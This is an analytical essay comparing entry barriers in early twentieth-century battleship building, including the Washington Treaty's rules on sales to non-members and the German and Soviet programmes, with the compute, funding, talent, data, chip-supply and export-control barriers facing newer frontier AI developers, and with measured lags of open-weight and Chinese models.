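*Hiei*, the first Japanese copy of *Kongo*, took only two months longer to build than the original, though it still contained many British parts. Kawasaki and Mitsubishi, private companies that had not built a capital ship before, each needed six months more than Vickers. All three Japanese yards started before Vickers finished *Kongo*, so Japan could use what it was learning without waiting for the ship.

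Japan relied less and less on imported parts in the battleships that followed. *Nagato* entered service in November 1920 as the first battleship with 16-inch guns. In ten years Japan had gone from ordering *Kongo* abroad to leading the world, at least in gun size. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists ten capital ships that Japan could keep, of which only *Kongo* came from a foreign yard.

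Ten years is too short an estimate for a complete newcomer, though, because Japan had already operated modern battleships for more than a decade and had built large warships of its own. Japan took about 25 years to get from its first orders for modern battleships in Britain to *Nagato*. Its programme was also supported by two wars and a steady supply of orders, which Brazil and Chile did not have.

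### What the treaty let outsiders buy

Countries outside the Washington Treaty could still buy new battleships, though Articles XV to XVIII regulated the trade.

Under Article XV, new warships that a member's yards built for a non-member had to stay within the members' own limits for the same type of ship, which for battleships were 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Aircraft carriers for non-members could not exceed 27,000 tons, although each member could build two larger ones for itself. The article did not limit how many ships a non-member could order.

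The Washington Treaty's rule on building warships for non-members contained no waiting period. The ten-year building holiday appears in the rules for replacing the members' own ships. On the natural reading, a British yard could have started a 35,000-ton battleship for Chile in 1924, when it could not have started one for the Royal Navy.

Under Article XVI, when a yard in a member country took on a warship for a non-member, the member's government had to tell the other four promptly when the parties signed the contract and when the yard laid the keel. It also had to report the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught, and later its completion date and final measurements. It did not have to report the guns, even though Article XV limited them. The other members had no right to veto the order.

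Article XVII was a response to the seizures of 1914. A member at war could not use as a warship any vessel that its yards were building for another country or had finished but not delivered. This protected both member and non-member buyers. Article XXII allowed a member at war to suspend most of its treaty obligations, but not this one. However, Article XVII did not require the member to finish the ship, deliver it or refund the buyer, so a repeat of 1914 could still have left the Ottomans without their battleships.

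The protection ended with the treaty in 1936. When the Second World War began in September 1939, Britain took over six destroyers that its yards were building for Brazil.

Article XVIII of the Washington Naval Treaty closed the second-hand market. No member could give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship if it might then join a foreign navy. The rule, in force from 1923, would have barred Britain's sale of *Canada* to Chile in 1920 and the American sale of two older battleships to Greece in 1914. It mattered in 1922 because the United States, Britain and Japan were about to scrap many ships that smaller navies might have wanted to buy cheaply.

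Together, the articles gave the members some control over countries that had not signed the Washington Treaty. The fifteen yards that bid for Argentina's dreadnoughts were in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. The treaty bound four of those countries, and the peace treaty of 1919 barred Germany from exporting arms. A non-member that wanted a full-sized battleship therefore had to order it from a member, on the members' terms, or learn to build it. Controls on AI chips also work by restricting suppliers.

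The four articles left gaps because they covered warships but did not mention separate guns, armour plate, machine tools, drawings or engineers. A country outside the treaty could still hire a member's designers, as the Soviet Union later did. Sweden, which was also outside the treaty, could make fairly heavy guns, and its arms company Bofors supplied 10-inch guns for two small coastal ships that Finland began in 1929. At about 3,900 tons each, these ships were a ninth the size of a treaty battleship, but they still counted as capital ships under the treaty because their guns were bigger than 8 inches.

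### Germany returns after a ban

Germany was the outsider best able to build battleships, but the 1919 Treaty of Versailles stopped it for sixteen years. The treaty left the German navy six battleships from before the dreadnought era. Germany could replace each one only when it reached twenty years of age, with a ship of up to 10,000 tons.

German designers fitted six 11-inch guns to *Deutschland*, which officially met that 10,000-ton limit but weighed somewhat more. Germany began building the ship in 1929 and finished it in 1933. Most cruisers fast enough to catch it had much smaller guns, and most battleships were too slow. France responded by starting a new battleship, *Dunkerque*, in December 1932. So even a country that could not build a full-sized battleship could disturb the balance among the treaty's members.

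Hitler rejected the military limits of Versailles in March 1935. That June, Britain agreed that Germany could have a navy up to 35% the size of the British one. Germany was already building *Gneisenau* and *Scharnhorst*, battleships of about 32,000 tons. *Gneisenau* joined the fleet in May 1938, three years after its keel was laid. The navy gave both ships 11-inch guns in a turret based on *Deutschland*'s, partly because larger turrets would have taken much longer to develop. *Bismarck*, with 15-inch guns and a standard displacement of about 41,700 tons, followed in August 1940 after 50 months of building.

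Britain's smaller *King George V* took nearly four years to build over almost the same period, so German yards were hardly slower than British ones, even though Germany had not finished a full-sized battleship since 1917. A completely new producer could not have expected to build this quickly. Germany still had large shipyards, experienced engineers and Krupp, which had made guns for *Deutschland*. The 1935 ships also drew on several years of earlier design work, some of it done while the ban was still in force.

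Germany built no battleships from 1919 to 1935 because of the ban, so its absence is little evidence of how high the industrial barriers were. Once Germany ignored the ban, it had a battleship in service in just over three years and one with 15-inch guns in about five and a half. The second figure is close to the ordinary five-year lead time of an established navy.

### The Soviet Union and thick armour

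The Soviet Union is better evidence for an industrial barrier. No treaty barred it from building battleships, and Stalin badly wanted them. Russian yards had built seven dreadnoughts before the 1917 revolution, but the country had launched no battleship since and had lost much of the skill and plant it needed.

The Soviet government looked for help abroad. In 1936 the Italian shipbuilder Ansaldo designed a 42,000-ton battleship with 16-inch guns for the Soviet navy. The Washington Treaty, which still bound Italy, prohibited building a ship that size there for anyone, but it did not mention designs. The American design firm Gibbs & Cox also produced plans for the Soviets, though many US naval officers opposed the idea and no American yard built the ships.

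Soviet designers drew up a larger ship of their own, using some of the Italian ideas. Workers in Leningrad laid the keel of *Sovetsky Soyuz* in July 1938. It was to displace about 59,000 tons, more than *Bismarck*, and carry nine 16-inch guns. Other yards later began three sister ships.

Armour was the worst problem. The design called for side armour up to 420 millimetres thick, but Soviet plants could not make face-hardened armour, the best kind, in plates thicker than about 230 millimetres, so the builders had to use a weaker type for the thickest parts. The plants also delivered far less armour than the programme needed.

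Soviet industry also struggled to make turbines, so the Soviets ordered them from Brown Boveri in Switzerland. They produced a working 16-inch gun, which fired at German troops from a test mounting during the siege of Leningrad, but they never completed the turrets for the ships. In 1940 the government cancelled one of the four ships after inspectors found tens of thousands of bad rivets in its hull.

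The Soviet Union stopped work on *Sovetsky Soyuz* in July 1941, a few weeks after Germany invaded. The ship was about one-fifth complete after three years of building, whereas Germany had launched *Bismarck* in less than three years. The invasion ended the Soviet programme but cannot fully explain its failure, because the programme was already far behind.

It is harder to judge how much of the delay came from heavy industry. Stalin's purges removed senior naval officers and designers during planning. The Soviets also tried to build four of the world's largest battleships at once, instead of starting with one smaller ship. With a more modest programme, the same factories could well have produced a battleship, though its armour would probably have been thinner or poorer than that of its rivals.

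### What kept newcomers out

If the five powers had signed their 1922 treaty in early 1914, it would have left out Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Spain, which were all building dreadnoughts at home. By 1922 the peace treaty had disarmed Germany, Austria-Hungary no longer existed, Russia had gone through revolution and civil war, and dependence on British supplies had hampered Spain's building. War and its consequences had removed the first three from battleship building, so industrial barriers explain only the Spanish case well.

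Even after the war, more countries owned battleships than built them. Brazil and Argentina had two dreadnoughts each, Spain had three, Chile had one, and Turkey had the battlecruiser that Germany had given to the Ottomans. Soviet Russia had three that it could put back into service. These twelve ships were outside the treaty, though several were in poor condition and all but one or two were old designs. The treaty list covered the leading navies well but left out these other owners.

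No outsider used Article XV to order a new full-sized battleship from a member. Money is a likelier reason than industrial barriers or a loss of interest. *Minas Geraes* cost Brazil about £1.8 million. Each battlecruiser that Britain ordered in 1921 would have cost about five times as much, more than twice what Brazil had authorised for a whole fleet in 1905, partly because of wartime inflation and partly because the ships were much larger. Industrial barriers cannot explain the lack of orders, because a buyer did not need its own armour plant. Brazil and Chile had not lost all interest either, since both included more dreadnoughts in their plans after the war.

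Brazil's finances had been weak even before prices rose. Its budget deficit rose from $22 million in 1908 to $47 million in 1912, and its foreign debt reached about $500 million by 1913. The world depression after 1929 cut the export earnings of countries that depended on selling raw materials, such as Brazil and Chile.

Lack of need also played a part, although it is hard to separate from lack of money. The South American navies bought dreadnoughts mainly because their neighbours did, with Argentina responding to Brazil and Chile to Argentina. When Brazil put off its third ship in 1910, Argentina decided not to buy a third either. After the war none of them started another round of buying, so none had to respond. This restraint might have ended quickly if one of them had found the money for a new battleship.

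The Netherlands had more money and its own shipyards, and it twice came close to acquiring battleships or battlecruisers. A royal commission proposed nine dreadnoughts in 1913, and a bill to pay for four was ready in August 1914, when the First World War began. Between the wars, Dutch governments chose cheaper ships to defend their colonies in what is now Indonesia. In 1939 the navy planned battlecruisers with German technical help, but Germany invaded the following May. The main obstacles were political choice and war, though the navy's need for German help suggests that Dutch industry could not have done the work alone.

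The best evidence for industrial barriers is that Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Greece and the Ottoman Empire all ordered dreadnoughts from abroad but never built one. Japan did build them, after long practice and with steady orders, foreign partners and a government willing to keep paying. Most buyers could acquire a battleship in about three years if a seller was willing, but they still depended on the few countries that could make the guns, turrets and armour.

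## What a company needs to train a frontier model

Well-funded newcomers have needed about one and a half to two and a half years to train a model close to the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model 18 months after it started work in July 2023. Elon Musk's xAI took 23 months to reach Grok 3, and Moonshot took 28 to reach Kimi K2. All three bought or rented chips designed and made by other companies, much as Brazil bought its turrets from Armstrong. Paying for later models has been harder.

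### Chips, data centres and power

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips that work on the same calculation at once, in a data centre that can power and cool them. A common unit of computing capacity is the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's computing drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

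OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Renting compute makes entry easier, but it leaves a company dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under deals worth up to $120.5 billion. From early 2027, either side can end those deals on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The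 Ottoman navy similarly depended on British yards, though Anthropic has more suppliers to choose from.

A newcomer could in principle rent capacity too. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers above probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity between them at the end of 2025.

A large data centre usually takes longer to build than a model takes to train. The developer Crusoe broke ground on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. The first building was running by September 2025, about 15 months later, and Crusoe planned to finish the whole 1.2-gigawatt site in mid-2026, after about two years. xAI was much faster in Memphis, where it got 100,000 H100s running in 122 days in 2024. But it used an existing factory building, and it brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Like *Dreadnought*'s 14 months, the 122 days exclude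 a lot of work that others had already done.

Chips and data centres are a barrier in Bain's sense but mostly not in Stigler's. The price of renting them may be a partial exception. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's filing that short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than power under multi-year deals. A newcomer without customers can hardly promise to pay rent for five or twenty years, so it may have to pay the higher price. But Anthropic also paid the higher price when demand for its models exceeded the capacity it had under long-term deals.

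### Money

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Its filing of 2 November also listed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. In the 2 November filing, $213.8 billion of the commitments depended on conditions or could be terminated.

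Customers have paid for much of this growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI spent more heavily. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors cite figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion.

Smaller developers spend far less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at more than ten times that of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), combined. The underlying figures, which Epoch AI took from press reports on Anthropic and from the Chinese companies' share prospectuses, cover different periods:

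| Company | Period | Computing for research and training | Computing for customers | Total at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of 2025 | $4,100m | $2,700m | $6,800m |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142m | $38m | $240m |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183m | $9m | $384m |

Scaled up to a full year, MiniMax and Z.ai's combined spending was about $624 million, and Anthropic spent nearly 11 times as much. The ratio falls to about seven for research and training alone, because Anthropic spent so much on serving customers. But MiniMax and Z.ai are separate companies, and neither could use the other's chips. Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai on research and training, and about 22 times as much as MiniMax.

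The expense is a high barrier to entry under Bain's definition but not a barrier under Stigler's, as was the expense of a naval race. Competition also reduces what a newcomer can hope to earn, as in Schmalensee's model. According to Nolan's report on the filing, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

### Researchers and data

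According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies pay about twice as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Chinese developers spend less on staff than on computing. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $72 million on staff, about 23% of its expenses, compared with 59% on research computing.

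Experienced people can also carry knowledge from one company to the next. Three former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, before it had a product. New AI companies with money have found skilled staff more easily than British arms firms did, because those firms trained their apprentices over years. Pay is a moderate barrier in Bain's sense, but it is hard to call it one in Stigler's, because DeepSeek pays less than the companies it is trying to catch up with.

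Training data have become more expensive. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Early developers copied much of their text from the web without paying. Since then, many publishers have blocked such copying or started selling licences, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. If newcomers now have to buy text that established companies got for nothing, that is a barrier even by Stigler's definition, though the settlement shows that some established companies have had to pay afterwards.

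Recent models also learn by trial and error in training environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with automatic scoring. An environment might give the model a faulty program to repair and then run tests on the result. In 2025, Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but developers publish little about what they actually spend. Epoch AI thinks followers will probably have to build their own environments, even if they also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

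### Experiments and the final run

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a few months at most. The main stage of training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which comes to 54 days. Epoch AI assumes a round figure of three months for a typical run.

Most of the computing goes into the work before that run. Researchers test ideas on small models, generate data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on each part:

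| Company | Period | All research and training computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5,000m | 9.6% | about $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | about $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | about $27m |

The estimates for the Chinese companies are rough because Denain and Wu had to calculate the cost of each training run from the model's size, the chips' likely efficiency and rental prices. A single video model accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated total training cost.

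Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

A follower that knows which ideas worked for the leader should be able to skip some experiments. Its costs would then be lower than the pioneer's, as a latecomer's design costs could be in battleship building. A follower that saves this way should also spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. MiniMax spent a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and it spent about seven dollars on other research for every dollar on final runs. Three companies are too few to show whether followers generally save on experiments.

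### Newcomers since 2023

The table lists five companies that entered or greatly expanded their efforts from 2023 on, and one that had raised a lot of money but gave up.

| Company | Began | Already had | Known spending or funding | Furthest degree reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Musk's wealth and staff from leading laboratories | $12bn raised in 2024 | Led briefly in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | A hedge fund's money and about 10,000 Nvidia chips | $5.6m for V3's final run; total unknown | Produces |
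| Moonshot | March 2023 | A founder with a strong research record | More than $1bn raised in early 2024 | Produces |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Founders from Google DeepMind and Meta | About €2.8bn raised by September 2025 | Produces |
| Amazon | 2023, with its Titan models | A huge cloud business and its own AI chips | Not public | Produces |
| Inflection | 2022 | A co-founder of DeepMind and another experienced researcher | About $1.5bn raised | Produced, then stopped in 2024 |

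Only xAI came to lead, when its Grok 4 took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking in July 2025, 28 months after the company began. It later lost the lead, and by November 2026 *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) left it out of the three main contenders at the frontier. SpaceX, xAI's owner, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Lack of money does not explain this well, since SpaceX's share sale raised $75 billion at first and $86.2 billion in the end (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

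DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it covers only the rental price of the chips for V3's final run. DeepSeek states in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the total computing cost would have been about $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies in September 2026 of training on American models' answers, which the agencies said let DeepSeek understate its costs. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

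Moonshot has kept raising money. In July 2026, its Kimi K3 model drew comparisons with DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to CNA's *China's Moonshot AI chases 'DeepSeek moment' with much-hyped model* (2026). By September, Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong with the help of Western banks. Constantin notes in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026) that American export controls restrict chips but not capital.

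Mistral has trained a series of large models, up to Large 4 in 2026, without overtaking the leaders. Amazon had most of what a newcomer lacks, including data centres, chips and steady profits, but after more than three years its Ergo model was still about six months behind the leader in Raschka's comparison. Amazon may not have tried as hard as it could, since it owns part of Anthropic and earns money as its supplier.

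Inflection trained a good model but could not build a business on it. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. In March 2024 it released a model that, by its own tests, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than two weeks later Microsoft announced it was hiring two of the founders, and most of the staff followed. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. The Coventry Ordnance Works had a similar problem, with an expensive plant and too few orders.

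Computing capacity seems to be necessary for leading but not sufficient. Meta, an established developer, had a setback in 2025 even though it had about as much computing capacity as Anthropic. It postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and reportedly considered abandoning it. By November 2026 Meta was back in fourth place on Arena's user ranking.

Companies from other industries keep entering the AI market in China. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household devices, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached the marketplace's top three in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Gul treats that as Meituan's entry, though the company had published an earlier LongCat model in September 2025. OpenRouter measures use, which depends on price as well as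 quality, so these results show that the two companies can make models people want, but not that they are near the frontier.

People mostly remember the entrants that succeeded, so a list like this understates the risk of failure. Even so, at least five companies built their own large models within about three years, though far fewer took the lead.

### Where the chips come from

Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than can train models. The chip supply chain is the closest thing in AI to the armour works and gun pits of the battleship era. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD design others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

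China cannot buy EUV machines and makes little high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in presenting the controls as effective. But Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese developer Zhipu, has also said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Still, Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so the shortage does not prevent every Chinese company from producing a large model.

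The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers avoided the restrictions partly by renting the chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, issued a rule against this practice that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

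According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers anywhere in the world to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes those companies' foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, and linked data centres count as one. Centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

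The threshold is low. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

Training typically runs chips at about a quarter of their rated speed, so 760 H100s would need about a year for the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips with the same rated speed. A Chinese company could still rent several smaller, unconnected clusters for experiments, but they would be a poor substitute for one large cluster in a final run.

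Export controls are only partly a barrier under Stigler's definition. They raise costs for Chinese newcomers, but also for Chinese companies that have trained models for years, and they don't raise them for American newcomers. Bain's definition fits better, since the controls protect American developers from some of their rivals, both new and established.

### What Moonshot would lose

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The US rule allows for licences, so Moonshot may not lose all of it.

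Releasing models yearly instead of every six months would put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. The lag grows until the next release, by up to six months with a six-month interval (three on average) and up to twelve with a yearly one (six on average). Moonshot would be even further behind if it also had to train weaker models.

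Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), in November 2026, but is already behind schedule. One of the unnamed sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027.

By contrast, Z.ai's other release that month, GLM-5.4, has only 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Brendan Burke, an analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said Chinese laboratories had cut the cost of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, by about a factor of ten. He thought the shortage of chips had pushed them to find such methods. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, said Chinese models handled around 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably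 well" at a fifth of the price of American ones.

Kanitkar's figure is the price of using a finished model, which can be low even if training it was expensive. More efficient attention also helps with training, but American companies can adopt the same methods once they know about them and apply them to far more chips. For this reason, Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably cannot make up for a ten-fold gap in computing power, though it does not rule out a breakthrough that would. Evidence from late 2026 fits that view fairly well. Chinese companies produce strong models with much less computing power, but none of them leads the main overall rankings.

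## How far followers trail the leading models

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four months behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI. The same study also supports a lag of six months, and the score gap it found is equivalent to nearly seven months. All three figures are correct, but they use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. Differences in such rules explain much of the disagreement about how far behind Chinese or open-weight models are.

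### From scores to months

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI's study takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score up to that day and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the headline figure is the average lag over all the days.

The estimated lag depends on what "significantly" means. An ECI score is an estimate from an incomplete set of benchmark results, so Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples of those results and recalculates the scores. The study uses a generous threshold, treating the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an old leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

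Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how the choice of rule can change a model's measured lag. It scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's September data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was the first model to pass that level, with 158.6, so Kimi K3 was 133 days (4.4 months) behind under the strict rule. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so they would probably count as a tie under the generous rule. The lag would then be measured from no earlier than 23 April, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, and would be at most 84 days.

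The May study also measured the score gap. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The interval of 7 to 11 points converts to 6 to 9.4 months. The result is close to the strict figure of six months and well above the headline figure of four, mainly because the conversion doesn't allow for ties.

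It also assumes that the leading score climbs smoothly, but the score jumps on release days. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the model was 6.1 points behind the leader, which converts to 5.3 months. Three days later GPT-5.5 Pro came out and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months, although Kimi K2.6 had fallen only three days further behind when counted by dates.

The scores themselves also change, because Epoch AI re-estimates old ones as new benchmark results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May data but by 10.7 in the September data. The 8-point gap comes from the May data and the rate of 14 points a year from the September data, so converting the gap into time is a rough check, and counting dates is the better method.

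An earlier Epoch AI study, published in October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because the first study averaged over almost three years and the second over five months.

### Harder tests for open-weight models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. The better open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

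AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months combines the two results. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. In internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

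Kimi K3 also did worse on the long attack than its general scores would suggest. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best models used an average of 20 flaws to run code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

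More recent figures are near the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, 6 to 7 months behind on cyber skills. The cyber score combines many benchmarks, about fifteen in the version Epoch AI built to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. In September, Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

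Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, because anyone can look up the questions and developers can tune their models to them. In 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures measure the time from when a closed model first crosses a certain score on a benchmark, such as 50%, to when an open-weight model does the same, and they are based on about 110 such crossings.

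Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the private benchmarks, which include all three reasoning tests, also cover different skills. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and hosting faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, which could have made the closed models look better. Still, Epoch AI accepts that tuning probably makes its four-month figure too short.

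In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran their own selection of benchmarks, and Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

### Chinese and American models

The open-weight lag is the time before anyone can own a model as good as an earlier leader, and the Chinese lag is the time before Chinese companies can produce one. The two are easy to confuse because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed. There are exceptions in both countries, since Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private and OpenAI published those of gpt-oss-120b.

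Epoch AI found that from 2023 on, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Its comparison treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest gap was the time a Chinese model took to match GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. During that period, the best open-weight models, several of which were American, were closer to the leading models than Chinese models were.

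A model's estimated lag depends heavily on the method used to measure it, as with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026. The two ECI lags below are calculated from Epoch AI's September scores.

| Source of the estimate | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning and agent tasks | 3–6 |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI's scores, one-point tolerance | ECI | 6.5 |
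| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI's scores, higher score required | ECI | 8.5 |

DeepSeek's figure comes from its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, produced the figure of about eight months, using tests that included two sets of questions developers could not have trained on. DeepSeek has an interest in looking competitive, and The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. But CAISI's result is close to the strict figure from Epoch AI's scores, so there is little reason to think CAISI exaggerated much.

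The two-month difference between the ECI figures depends on tiny differences in score. V4 Pro scored 0.76 points below GPT-5 and 1.05 points below GPT-5 Pro, so the one-point tolerance covers only GPT-5. If V4 Pro had scored 0.05 points higher, the tolerance would have covered both models, and the lag would have been 5.2 months instead of 6.5.

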